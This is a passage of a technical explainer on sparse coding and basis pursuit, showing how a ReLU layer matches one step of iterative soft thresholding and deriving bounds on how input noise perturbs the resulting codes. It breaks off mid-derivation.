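# Sparse coding and basis pursuit as a model of neural network layers, and what it predicts about robustness to input noise

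## Sparse coding, basis pursuit and the kinds of input noise

Sparse coding describes a signal, such as a sound or an image, as a combination of a few patterns from a large stock. Engineers use it to compress and clean data, and neuroscientists have used it to model vision. One common type of artificial neural network layer also computes something close to the first step of a sparse coding algorithm. Neural networks that classify images can give a wrong answer after a change to the picture that a person would hardly notice. Signal processing has theorems that bound the change noise can cause in a sparse description. How much these theorems can explain about neural networks, or help make them more robust, depends on how closely the networks correspond to sparse coding.

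### The sparse model

A greyscale image patch of 16 by 16 pixels can be written as a vector x of d = 256 brightness values. Most patches of a natural scene are much simpler than 256 independent numbers would allow. A patch might show the rim of a leaf, perhaps with a twig behind it, and could be described briefly by the position, angle and strength of two or three edges.

In the sparse model, the input is x = Dz, where the matrix D is the dictionary and the vector z is the code. Each of the p columns of D is an atom, a single pattern (here a small picture of an edge) scaled to unit length. The code has one coefficient per atom, and only k coefficients are nonzero. The positions of those k coefficients form the support of the code.

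A dictionary of edges with a good match for every position, angle and width soon has more atoms than the patch has pixels (p > d). Such a dictionary is overcomplete, and its codes are ambiguous. The equation x = Dz has more unknowns than equations, so if it has one solution, it has infinitely many. For example, let the atoms be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and let x = (1, 1). The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) both reproduce x exactly. The usual choice in linear algebra is the code with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and uses all three atoms. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, showed the same effect in a realistic dictionary. They built a signal from a single atom, and the least-squares code spread it over many.

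In the plane, (0, 0, √2) is the only code with a single non-zero coefficient, so asking for the fewest non-zero coefficients selects it. Useful dictionaries can be nearly this small. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) fitted a sparse model with non-negative coefficients to the colours of natural images, where each data point has three dimensions, one for each type of cone cell in the eye. When the model had six atoms, they lined up with red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, and the codes almost never combined opposites such as red and green.

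### Basis pursuit

Written as an optimisation problem, the search for the sparsest code is

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to Dz = x,

where ‖z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The direct method is to try every possible support. With 200 atoms and 10 non-zero coefficients there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ supports to try. No cunning shortcut is likely to work in every case, because the problem is NP-hard, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in their review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*: an efficient method for all dictionaries and signals would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has one.

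Basis pursuit replaces the count with the sum of absolute coefficients, ‖z‖₁:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard linear programming software can solve it. An example in the plane shows why it favours sparse codes. Every code for x = (1, 1) has the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t√2) for some t. The sum of squares is smallest at t = ½, halfway between the two sparse codes. The sum of absolute values falls steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 1.41 at t = 1 and then rises again, so its minimum is at t = 1, where the first two coefficients are zero. Small coefficients add very little to the sum of squares, so spreading the signal over many atoms can lower that sum, whereas the absolute value penalises each unit of a coefficient equally, whatever the coefficient's size.

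Real data rarely fit Dz = x exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second form,

minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which statisticians also call the lasso. The first term measures the misfit, and the penalty weight λ sets the price of non-zero coefficients. As λ shrinks to zero the solution approaches that of the exact problem; when λ is large enough, the code is zero and the whole signal counts as noise. For random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each entry, Chen and colleagues suggested λ = σ√(2 log p), about 3.5σ for a dictionary of 512 atoms. An equivalent version fixes the permitted misfit in advance and minimises ‖z‖₁ within it.

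Sparse coding and basis pursuit developed separately. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, asked what dictionary suits natural images. They took 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest and adjusted 192 patterns, over about 400,000 presentations, to reduce reconstruction error plus a penalty on codes that weren't sparse. The patterns became small, oriented edges at several scales, much like the stimuli that best excite simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis, the standard alternative, gives patterns that cover the whole patch and don't resemble any known cortical receptive field. The dictionary had fewer patterns (192) than pixels (256), so it was not overcomplete in the sense of p > d. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the overcomplete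 case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Chen and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 1998, started from fixed dictionaries of waves and pulses and asked how to find the code. One of their test signals combined six atoms, four of them close together in time and frequency. Basis pursuit identified all six, while a greedy method that adds one atom at a time confused the neighbouring ones. Basis pursuit took 11.7 seconds on a workstation of the period, compared with 0.2 seconds for least squares.

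### When the sparsest code is unique

Basis pursuit can fail if atoms are too similar. The simplest measure of similarity is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Since atoms have length 1, μ lies between 0 (all atoms at right angles) and 1 (two atoms identical up to sign). An overcomplete dictionary always has μ above zero.

The second measure is the RIP constant, short for restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005). For a given k, it is the smallest number δₖ such that

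(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most k non-zero entries. A small δₖ means that D nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors, as a set of perpendicular atoms would.

Two unit-length atoms at an angle of 60 degrees show how μ and δₖ are related. Their inner product is ½, so μ = ½. The code (1, 1)/√2 has length 1, and the squared length of Dz is 1.5 because the atoms partly reinforce each other. For (1, −1)/√2, they partly cancel, and the squared length is 0.5. These are the largest and smallest squared lengths for any code of length 1, so δ₂ = ½ as well. In general, atoms of unit length have δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = μ. For larger k, Kümmerle and Mixon (2026) recall in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* that δₖ is at most (k − 1)μ.

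From that inequality follows the basic uniqueness result. If x has a code with

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero entries, then no other code for x is as sparse. Suppose there were a second code z′ with k or fewer non-zero entries. The difference z − z′ would have at most 2k, and D would map it to zero, since both codes give x. But the squared length of D(z − z′) is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ times that of z − z′, and the condition on k makes this factor positive. The difference must therefore be zero. Under the same condition, basis pursuit in its exact form finds this sparsest code. In the three-atom example μ is 0.71 and the limit is 1.2, which covers the one-atom code and nothing more.

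The condition guarantees recovery but is very conservative. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary with d = 100 and p = 200, generated signals from codes with known supports, and ran basis pursuit 100 times for each value of k. The coherence was 0.424, which puts the limit at about 1.7, so the theorem covered only signals made of a single atom. Basis pursuit recovered the code for every k up to 26. Even with a better dictionary of this size, the limit would stay below 8, because a general lower bound on coherence keeps μ above 0.07.

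RIP constants allow sharper theorems than coherence but are harder to compute. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that computing them is NP-hard in general, whereas computing coherence takes only a table of inner products. With high probability, random matrices have small RIP constants for k almost proportional to d, but proving this for a particular matrix is much harder. Coherence alone can certify a small δₖ only for k below roughly √d, and for years explicit constructions barely exceeded that limit. Kümmerle and Mixon raised the exponent of d from just over ½ to ⅔. For the weights of a trained network, which are neither random nor designed to have small RIP constants, coherence is often the only one of the two measures that anyone can compute.

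### The ReLU layer

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In an ordinary layer, each unit has a list of weights, called a filter, and a number called a bias. The unit takes the inner product of its filter with the input, adds the bias, and applies an activation function. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With the filters as the columns of a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, the output is

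ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU(u) = max(u, 0).

With the three atoms of the plane as filters and every bias set to −0.2, the input (1, 1) gives the output (0.8, 0.8, 1.21). A negative bias acts as a threshold, so units with weak responses output zero, which is why the outputs of ReLU layers often contain many zeros. A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position of the image. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, write this as the same formula with a larger matrix, whose columns are all the shifted copies of the filters. For a greyscale image, two or more filters are enough to make W overcomplete.

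ReLU outputs are never negative, while the coefficients in z may be. Papyan and colleagues point out that requiring non-negative coefficients does not reduce expressive power, because a dictionary containing every atom of D and its negative can represent anything D can represent with signed coefficients. But an atom and its negative have an absolute inner product of 1, so the doubled dictionary has μ = 1 and the uniqueness condition gives no useful guarantee. The condition therefore has to be applied to D before the doubling.

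After the last layer, a simple classifier turns the output into a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights, biases and classifier together to reduce errors on labelled examples. The usual training objective does not reward a layer for representing its input as a sparse combination of its filters.

### Kinds of noise, and two meanings of stability

Noise here means a vector e of length at most ε that is added to the input. Noise vectors of the same length can cause very different amounts of error, depending on their source.

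Random noise, such as the grain of a camera sensor, is independent of the model. If every pixel of the 256-pixel patch receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then e has length about 16σ, but its inner product with any one atom is typically only about σ, because the noise spreads over all directions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. With the same length of 16σ, it can point along one atom and shift that atom's response by the full 16σ. Image corruption, such as blur, fog or heavy compression, lies between the two. It has structure and depends on the picture, though it isn't chosen to mislead the model. The difference between the clean and the corrupted image can be far longer than any ε for which a bound is informative.

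Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, assume only that the noise e has length at most ε. Their bounds on the error in the code therefore hold for adversarial noise as well as for sensor grain. Because the bounds cover the worst case, they overestimate the error that grain typically causes.

The word "stable" needs similar care. It can mean that the output moves little when the input does, or that the output stays close to the true code, the one that generated the signal. The example in the plane separates the two. The true code of x = (1, 1) is (0, 0, 1.41). Add the noise e = (0.05, −0.05), of length 0.07, and solve basis pursuit for the clean and the noisy input:

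| Penalty weight λ | Code of clean input | Code of noisy input | Distance moved | Noisy code's distance from true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact form) | (0, 0, 1.41) | (0.10, 0, 1.34) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | (0, 0, 1.21) | (0, 0, 1.21) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |

The output is perfectly steady at both λ = 1.5 and λ = 0.2, but at λ = 1.5 it carries no information about the input. At λ = 0.2 it has the right support, though the penalty has shrunk the coefficient. The exact form gives the code nearest to the true one, but the noise has added a false atom to the support. Donoho and colleagues treat whether the support is correct as a separate question, since a code can be close to the true one and still have the wrong non-zero entries.

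A recovery bound implies a bound on movement, because if the codes of the clean and noisy inputs both lie within some distance of the true code, they lie within twice that distance of each other. The reverse does not hold. In one sentence of their introduction, Papyan and colleagues move between the two meanings, treating a bounded change in the output as a sign that the network recovers the underlying codes. This is natural in their model, which assumes that every signal has such codes. A photograph comes with no true code to compare against, and what matters in practice for a classifier is whether the output moves far enough to change the label.

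## How a ReLU layer approximates sparse coding

A ReLU layer outputs ReLU(Wᵀx + b). If its filters are the atoms of a dictionary D and every bias is −λ, the output is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ). When the atoms are at right angles to one another, this is the exact solution of basis pursuit with non-negative coefficients. For other dictionaries, it is the first step of an iterative algorithm that usually needs many more steps.

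### The exact case

Take a single atom whose coefficient z may not be negative, and let v be its inner product with the input. Apart from a constant, the basis pursuit objective is

½(v − z)² + λz.

The slope in z is z − v + λ, so the minimum lies at z = v − λ. If v is below λ, that point is negative and the best permitted value is z = 0. One formula covers both cases:

z = max(v − λ, 0) = ReLU(v − λ).

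This function is non-negative soft thresholding. Ordinary soft thresholding, which allows coefficients of either sign, moves v towards zero by λ and gives zero when v is between −λ and λ. Papyan and colleagues based their account of neural networks on this identity, and mention that Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015. Bowren found the identity independently in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (2021), after accidentally assuming that the atoms in a sparse coding model were orthogonal.

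With several atoms, the misfit term expands to

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖x‖² − zᵀDᵀx + ½zᵀDᵀDz.

The matrix DᵀD contains the inner products between all pairs of atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, DᵀD is the identity matrix, so no term of the objective involves two different coefficients. The problem then splits into p separate problems of the kind just solved, and ReLU(Dᵀx − λ) solves them all at once. But a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary, which has more than d of them, can't all be perpendicular.

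When atoms overlap, the layer no longer solves basis pursuit, but it still exactly minimises ½‖z − Dᵀx‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over non-negative z. This objective fits the code z to the atoms' responses to the input, Dᵀx, whereas basis pursuit uses the code to reconstruct the input itself.

### What a single step omits

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves basis pursuit for any dictionary. Its update, for non-negative codes, is

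z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. The vector x − Dz is the part of the input that the current code fails to explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives each atom's response to this remainder, and adding η times the result to z is a gradient step that reduces the misfit. The ReLU then applies the sparsity penalty. If the algorithm starts from z = 0, the remainder is the whole input, and with η = 1 the first update is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ), the output of the layer.

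From the second step onwards the update contains something that the layer lacks. Written out for the coefficient of atom j, again with η = 1, it is

zⱼ ← ReLU(dⱼᵀx − Σ(dⱼᵀdᵢ)zᵢ − λ),

where the sum runs over all atoms i other than j. Each active atom lowers the response of every atom that resembles it, in proportion to its own coefficient and to their inner product. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call this mutual inhibition. Their illustration is a pair of filters for edges of nearly the same orientation. If the image contains an edge that fits the first filter, the first coefficient alone can reconstruct it well, and sparse coding switches the second one off. A single layer activates both, because it computes each response without regard to the others.

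Let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input be (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 0.5. The input equals the third atom, so a sparse code needs only that atom. The three responses are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, all above the threshold, so the ReLU layer gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), while basis pursuit gives (0, 0, 0.5). In basis pursuit, the correction for the third coefficient subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the first response and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from the second. This leaves 0.3 and 0.4, both below the threshold, so the first two coefficients are zero.

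ISTA with step size ½ gets there gradually:

| Code | Coefficients | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 |
| ReLU layer | (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.475 |
| ISTA, step 1 | (0.05, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.406 |
| ISTA, step 2 | (0, 0.125, 0.3) | 0.395 |
| ISTA, step 6 | (0, 0, 0.452) | 0.376 |
| Basis pursuit | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.375 |

The first false atom drops out at step 2 and the second at step 6. After that, each step halves the remaining distance to the solution. The first ISTA code is exactly half the ReLU layer's output, because changing the size of a step from zero rescales the code without changing its support. A smaller step therefore lowers the objective further here but leaves both false atoms in place, and only the correction removes them.

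The layer's step size of 1 is also too large for ISTA's convergence guarantee. Papyan and colleagues cite the condition that η must be less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. In the example that eigenvalue is 2, so η must be less than 1. The largest eigenvalue is always at least p/d, so a dictionary with at least twice as many atoms as dimensions rules out a step size of 1. An ordinary layer takes only one step, so it can't diverge, but adding more steps requires a smaller step size.

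For any one atom, the missing correction is at most the dictionary's mutual coherence μ times the sum of the other coefficients' absolute values. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular and few of them are active, a single step comes close to the full solution. Error bounds for the layer also depend on the coherence and the number of active atoms.

### A sparse model for a stack of layers

A network has many layers, and the input to the second is the code from the first. For this to be sparse coding again, that code must itself be a combination of a few patterns. Papyan and colleagues turned this requirement into a model of the signal:

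x = D₁z₁, z₁ = D₂z₂, and so on down to the last code,

with every code sparse. If the atoms of D₁ are edges, an atom of D₂ could be an arrangement of edges that makes a corner. The columns of the product D₁D₂ are then pictures of corners, which Papyan and colleagues call molecules. The same image is a combination of some edges and also a combination of fewer corners, and both descriptions are exact.

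Papyan and colleagues use convolutional dictionaries and count only the non-zero coefficients whose atoms touch a given patch, then take the largest count over all patches. A large photograph needs more atoms than a small one, and a limit such as k < ½(1 + 1/μ) on the whole image would allow very few. For a one-dimensional signal with m filters of length n, (2n − 1)m coefficients can affect a patch. If a signal has a set of codes whose largest patch count is below ½(1 + 1/μ) in every layer, no other set of codes for that signal meets the same limit.

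The simplest way to estimate the codes is to apply soft thresholding once per layer:

ẑ₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀx − λ₁), ẑ₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀẑ₁ − λ₂), and so on.

This is layered thresholding, the same formula as the forward pass of a convolutional network with filters D₁, D₂, … and biases −λ₁, −λ₂, …. Papyan and colleagues conclude that running such a network implicitly assumes their model of the signal. *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (2017) describes the forward pass more modestly, as "a very crude pursuit algorithm", where pursuit means the search for a sparse code.

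The model requires the code at every layer to be sparse, which restricts the dictionaries. Suppose z₂ has four non-zero entries and each atom of D₂ has five. Then z₁ = D₂z₂ has at most 20, which is sparse if the layer is large. If the atoms of D₂ have no zeros, z₁ will usually have none either, however sparse z₂ is. Codes therefore tend to become denser from the deepest layer back towards the input, so Papyan and colleagues could not use arbitrary dictionaries to generate signals that obey the model. They had to choose sparse filters and skip positions at regular intervals.

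Codes estimated layer by layer also fail to satisfy the chain of equations exactly. Sulam, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *On Multi-Layer Basis Pursuit, Efficient Algorithms and Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that each code reconstructs the previous one only approximately, so multiplying the last code by all the dictionaries doesn't return the input. Solving basis pursuit properly at each layer doesn't fix this. In the three-atom example, the basis pursuit code (0, 0, 0.5) reconstructs (0.3, 0.4), half of the input, because the penalty shrinks its one nonzero coefficient. Sulam and colleagues instead proposed a single optimisation problem for the whole network and an iterative algorithm whose first iteration is again an ordinary forward pass.

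### Unrolling the algorithm into a network

One ISTA step has the form of a ReLU layer, so several steps can be written as several layers. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a review of this technique, traces it to Gregor and LeCun. The layers of an unrolled ISTA all have the same weights, and each receives the original input x along with the previous code, so the network is recurrent. It also resembles a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Papyan and colleagues note that the match is inexact, and an ordinary residual network learns separate weights for each block.

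Layered basis pursuit applies this at every layer. With one ISTA step per layer, starting from zero and with step size 1, it reduces to the standard forward pass. A five-layer network with ten steps in each layer becomes a 50-step network. The extra steps add the missing correction to an existing architecture without adding filters or other parameters, but they require more computation.

Gregor and LeCun wanted to reduce that price. They wrote the ISTA update as

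z ← h(Ax + Sz),

where h is soft thresholding. ISTA prescribes A = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD and a threshold of ηλ. In learned ISTA, or LISTA, training sets A, S and the thresholds so that the output after a fixed number of steps comes as close as possible to the exact code. The training data were 10 × 10 patches of natural images with their exact codes, for one dictionary of 100 atoms and another of 400. The comparison included FISTA, a version of ISTA that adds momentum to converge faster, and a single trained layer without any inhibition. The table gives the squared error relative to the exact code:

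| Dictionary | FISTA, 1 step | One trained layer with soft thresholding | LISTA, 1 step | LISTA, 3 steps | LISTA, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms | 21 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 atoms | 22 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

Training the weights helps a lot, even for a single layer. After training, one round of inhibition still halves the remaining error. Removing about 80 per cent of the connections in S raised the error only from about 1.6 to 2.0. FISTA needed 18 iterations with the smaller dictionary and 35 with the larger one to match one iteration of LISTA.

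LISTA is fast because it specialises in inputs like those it was trained on. Gregor and LeCun warn that the network is not guaranteed to converge to the exact code if it runs for more steps than in training. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) reviews later work that established conditions the weights must meet for LISTA to work for all sparse vectors.

The accuracy of the code mattered less for classification. Gregor and LeCun also trained a simple classifier on codes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a second learned method based on coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. The classifier got 2.65 per cent of the digits wrong with codes from no iterations, which leaves one trained layer, and 2.15 per cent wrong with exact codes. When the codes represented overlapping patches instead of whole digits, the error rates were 1.66 and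 1.33 per cent. These tests used clean images, so they did not measure robustness to noise.

Better training can't close the gap entirely. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that one linear map followed by one nonlinearity cannot recover all codes with up to k non-zero entries, for k of two or more, even when the dictionary allows a better algorithm to recover them. Before the nonlinearity, the layer's p responses are a linear function of only d input numbers, so they span at most d of the p dimensions, and a function that acts on each response separately cannot map them all to the correct codes. The theorem is about recovering every such code with the same layer, so it is compatible with earlier results in which a ReLU layer does well on a particular distribution of signals.

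O'Neill and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break the internal activity of a language model into interpretable features. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is a single layer, often with a ReLU, and a second linear map reconstructs the input from the encoder's code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder is closer to the theory than a layer in an image classifier is, because its training objective rewards both reconstruction and sparsity.

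### Where the match is loose

Training doesn't constrain the sign or size of a classifier's biases. They can safely differ between units, since each coefficient can have its own λ. But a positive bias corresponds to a negative λ, which rewards a large coefficient instead of penalising it. The unit can then be active even if the input doesn't contain its pattern, and Bowren's derivation no longer holds. A bias close to zero leaves hardly any sparsity penalty. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey require λ to be non-negative in their networks, which rules out positive biases.

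Trained filters rarely have unit length, but within one layer this only changes the threshold and the scale of the output. A filter of length 2 with bias −1, for example, gives the same output as a unit-length atom with λ = 0.5, multiplied by 2. The factor of 2 then passes to the next layer, where it changes the effective atoms and their coherence. The coherence calculated directly from a deep layer's filters can therefore differ from the coherence that applies to the rescaled codes.

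Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's response using its mean and spread over the current batch of training images, so during training the threshold for one image depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the shift and scale are constants that can be merged into the weights and biases. The designer of an iterative network must also decide whether to normalise at every step. Cazenavette and colleagues take the scale and offset from the initial forward pass and keep them fixed for the remaining steps.

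Pooling, which usually replaces a small neighbourhood of outputs with their maximum, has no counterpart in the sparse model. Bowren's derivation excludes it, and Papyan and colleagues also leave it out, citing a study in which convolutions that skip positions replaced pooling without loss of accuracy on several image classification tasks. Skipping positions fits the model easily because it deletes columns from D, and the remaining atoms should overlap less.

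Skip connections carry a layer's output past the next layers and add it in further on. They don't fit the chain of equations, because each code in the chain has to reconstruct only the one before it. Cazenavette and colleagues include them by joining the codes of all layers into one long vector with one large dictionary, in which a skip connection is another block of entries.

Training for labels instead of reconstruction is a larger departure from sparse coding than any of these. Researchers had already used labels to learn sparse coding dictionaries and classifiers jointly. Papyan and colleagues show that this joint problem, with layered thresholding used to find the codes, is identical to training a convolutional network, but only in its formula. The label loss has no reconstruction term, so a network that tells cats from dogs can ignore the sofa behind them, although a code that reconstructs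 the photograph must include it. Li, Feng and Zhou (2024), in *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a penalty on ‖z‖₁ for the early layers to the usual loss. This encourages sparsity but still doesn't train the filters to reconstruct anything. Whether trained filters and outputs nevertheless come close to the model has to be measured.

### Other activations and attention

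ReLU and many other activation functions are proximity operators. Given a response v, a proximity operator returns the number t that minimises g(t) + ½(v − t)², where g is a penalty function. For ReLU, g is zero when t is non-negative and infinite otherwise. Adding λt to this penalty gives ReLU with threshold λ. *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* (2026) derives the penalty for SoftPlus, a smoothed ReLU. SoftPlus is positive for every input, however, so its codes contain no zeros and there is no sparse support to recover.

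Li and colleagues prove that for suitably sparse signals there is a ReLU network that approximates the codes of all layers, with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. They obtain a similar result, with an extra error term, for leaky ReLU and ELU, two variants that give small non-zero outputs for negative responses. They also extend the result to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, because attention can imitate any convolutional network. These proofs establish only that some choice of weights does sparse coding, which is much weaker than showing that training finds those weights.

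Other work builds the algorithm directly into the transformer. In *Covariance-Aware Transformers for Quadratic Programming and Decision Making* (2026), linear attention carries out the gradient step and a two-layer ReLU network carries out signed soft thresholding, so one transformer block performs exactly one ISTA update. Two ReLUs are enough for the thresholding, because ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ) shrinks v towards zero by θ whether v is positive or negative. The weights come from the construction, and in the paper's tests such a transformer converged at almost the same rate as ISTA.

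CRATE, presented in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), keeps the structure and learns the weights. In each layer, an attention block first compresses the data towards a set of low-dimensional subspaces, and an ISTA block then makes the result sparser over a learned dictionary. In trained CRATE models, measured compression and sparsity both improve from layer to layer, as intended. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) derives an attention-only network by unrolling a different algorithm for a related objective.

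According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU in the feed-forward blocks of most current language models. The most common type, SwiGLU, appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. SwiGLU computes two linear responses to the input, applies a smooth function called SiLU to one of them and multiplies the results. For sufficiently negative inputs, SiLU decreases as the input increases, whereas the proximity operator of a convex penalty never does, so no convex penalty turns SiLU into a thresholding step. Multiplying by the second response takes the block further from ReLU(Dᵀx − λ).

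## Why basis pursuit limits the effect of noise in one layer

Let a true code z with k non-zero entries generate the clean input x = Dz, and let e be noise of length at most ε. An algorithm receives the noisy input x + e and the dictionary D, and returns an estimate ẑ. The largest possible distance between ẑ and z depends on how similar the atoms are and whether the algorithm selects the right ones. Basis pursuit is better than a ReLU layer at selecting the right atoms, but when both select the same atoms, the ReLU layer can be less sensitive to noise.

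### Sparse codes that fit the same input lie close together

The true code fits the noisy input to within ε, because the misfit is the noise itself. Suppose that ẑ also has at most k non-zero entries and also fits the noisy input to within ε. Then Dz and Dẑ both lie within ε of the same point, so they are at most 2ε apart. The difference ẑ − z has at most 2k non-zero entries, and the RIP constant for 2k entries, written δ here, limits how much D can shrink it:

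(1 − δ)‖ẑ − z‖² ≤ ‖D(ẑ − z)‖² ≤ 4ε².

Dividing and taking the square root gives

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, start their analysis of classifiers from this bound. Since δ is at most (2k − 1)μ, replacing it with that value gives a bound that can be computed from the coherence μ. (The paper prints this inequality reversed, but its proof uses it correctly.) For a dictionary with μ = 0.05, the error is at most 2.7ε with five active atoms and 8.9ε with ten. With eleven, the expression under the root is negative and the bound no longer applies. The number of active atoms must be below ½(1 + 1/μ), the same condition that guarantees a unique code without noise.

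The bound can't be improved much. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.8 and the input lies midway between them, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both miss the input by 0.316. The codes are 1.41 apart, which is 4.47 times that error. The formula gives the same ratio, because δ = 0.8 and 2/√0.2 = 4.47. The input doesn't determine which code generated it, so any algorithm must be wrong by at least half the distance between the codes for one of them.

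This result applies to any sparse code that fits, regardless of which algorithm found it. It does not provide a way to find such a code, and finding the sparsest one is NP-hard in general. Thresholding and basis pursuit each need a separate proof.

### What thresholding needs

A layer computes one inner product per atom. For atom j and the noisy input, it is

dⱼᵀ(x + e) = zⱼ + Σ(dⱼᵀdᵢ)zᵢ + dⱼᵀe,

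where the sum runs over the active atoms other than j. The layer needs zⱼ, but it gets zⱼ plus interference from the other atoms plus noise. Let a and b be the smallest and largest absolute values among the non-zero coefficients. Each interfering atom contributes at most μb, and the noise contributes at most ε because the atom has length 1. The response of an active atom therefore has an absolute value of at least a − (k − 1)μb − ε, and that of an inactive atom is at most kμb + ε. A threshold λ separates the two groups if it lies between these numbers, and there is room for one only if

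k < ½(1 + a/(μb)) − ε/(μb).

Under this condition, Papyan and colleagues prove that soft thresholding finds exactly the right support, with an error of at most

√k · (ε + (k − 1)μb + λ).

Their proof covers signed coefficients, and so a two-sided version of the ReLU.

For a dictionary with μ = 0.05 and coefficients that all lie between 1 and 2, the condition gives a limit of 5.5 when there is no noise, so thresholding can handle five active atoms. Noise of length 0.1 lowers the limit to 4.5. If the largest coefficient is ten times the smallest, the limit is 1.5 even without noise, because the interference from one strong atom can exceed the response to a weak one. An image with one sharp edge and several faint ones is an example.

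The threshold must also suit the contrast of the input. With four active atoms, coefficients between 1 and 2, and no noise, λ must lie between 0.40 and 0.70. Halving the contrast halves every coefficient and lowers the permitted range to 0.20 to 0.35, which does not overlap the first. A layer's biases are the same for every image, so no single bias would satisfy the theorem at both contrasts. Papyan and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation and similar techniques help with uneven coefficients, but they leave the analysis to later work. They also note that the ratio of smallest to largest coefficient comes from a worst-case argument and may matter less in practice.

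Even without noise, the error bound is not zero, because it still includes the interference term and λ, which must exceed kμb. Hard thresholding would remove λ from the bound because it does not shrink the responses it keeps. Papyan and colleagues suggest that networks use the ReLU anyway because the jump in the hard threshold would make training more difficult.

### What basis pursuit needs

Tropp (2006), in *Just Relax*, studied convex methods for identifying which atoms took part in a noisy signal and for approximating their coefficients. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, credit to that work the guarantee on which most of the later theory relies. If

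k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ) and λ = 4ε,

then basis pursuit has a unique solution, the solution contains no atom from outside the true support, and every coefficient is within 7.5ε of its true value. It may miss a small coefficient, but it finds every one whose absolute value is above 7.5ε. Donoho and colleagues proved related bounds on the total error in the same year.

The constants follow from a short argument. Suppose at first that basis pursuit may use only the atoms of the true support S. Let D_S contain those atoms and let G = D_SᵀD_S be the table of their inner products. At the minimum, the inner product of every active atom with the unexplained remainder is λ or −λ. Solving these equations gives

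ẑ − z = G⁻¹(D_Sᵀe − λg),

where the entries of g lie between −1 and 1. No entry of the bracket can exceed ε + λ, which is 5ε. Multiplying by G⁻¹ enlarges the largest entry by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). The condition on k keeps (k − 1)μ below ⅓, so this factor is less than 1.5, and 1.5 × 5ε = 7.5ε.

It remains to check that no other atom would enter if it were allowed to. The inner product of an outside atom with the remainder is at most

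ε + λ · kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ).

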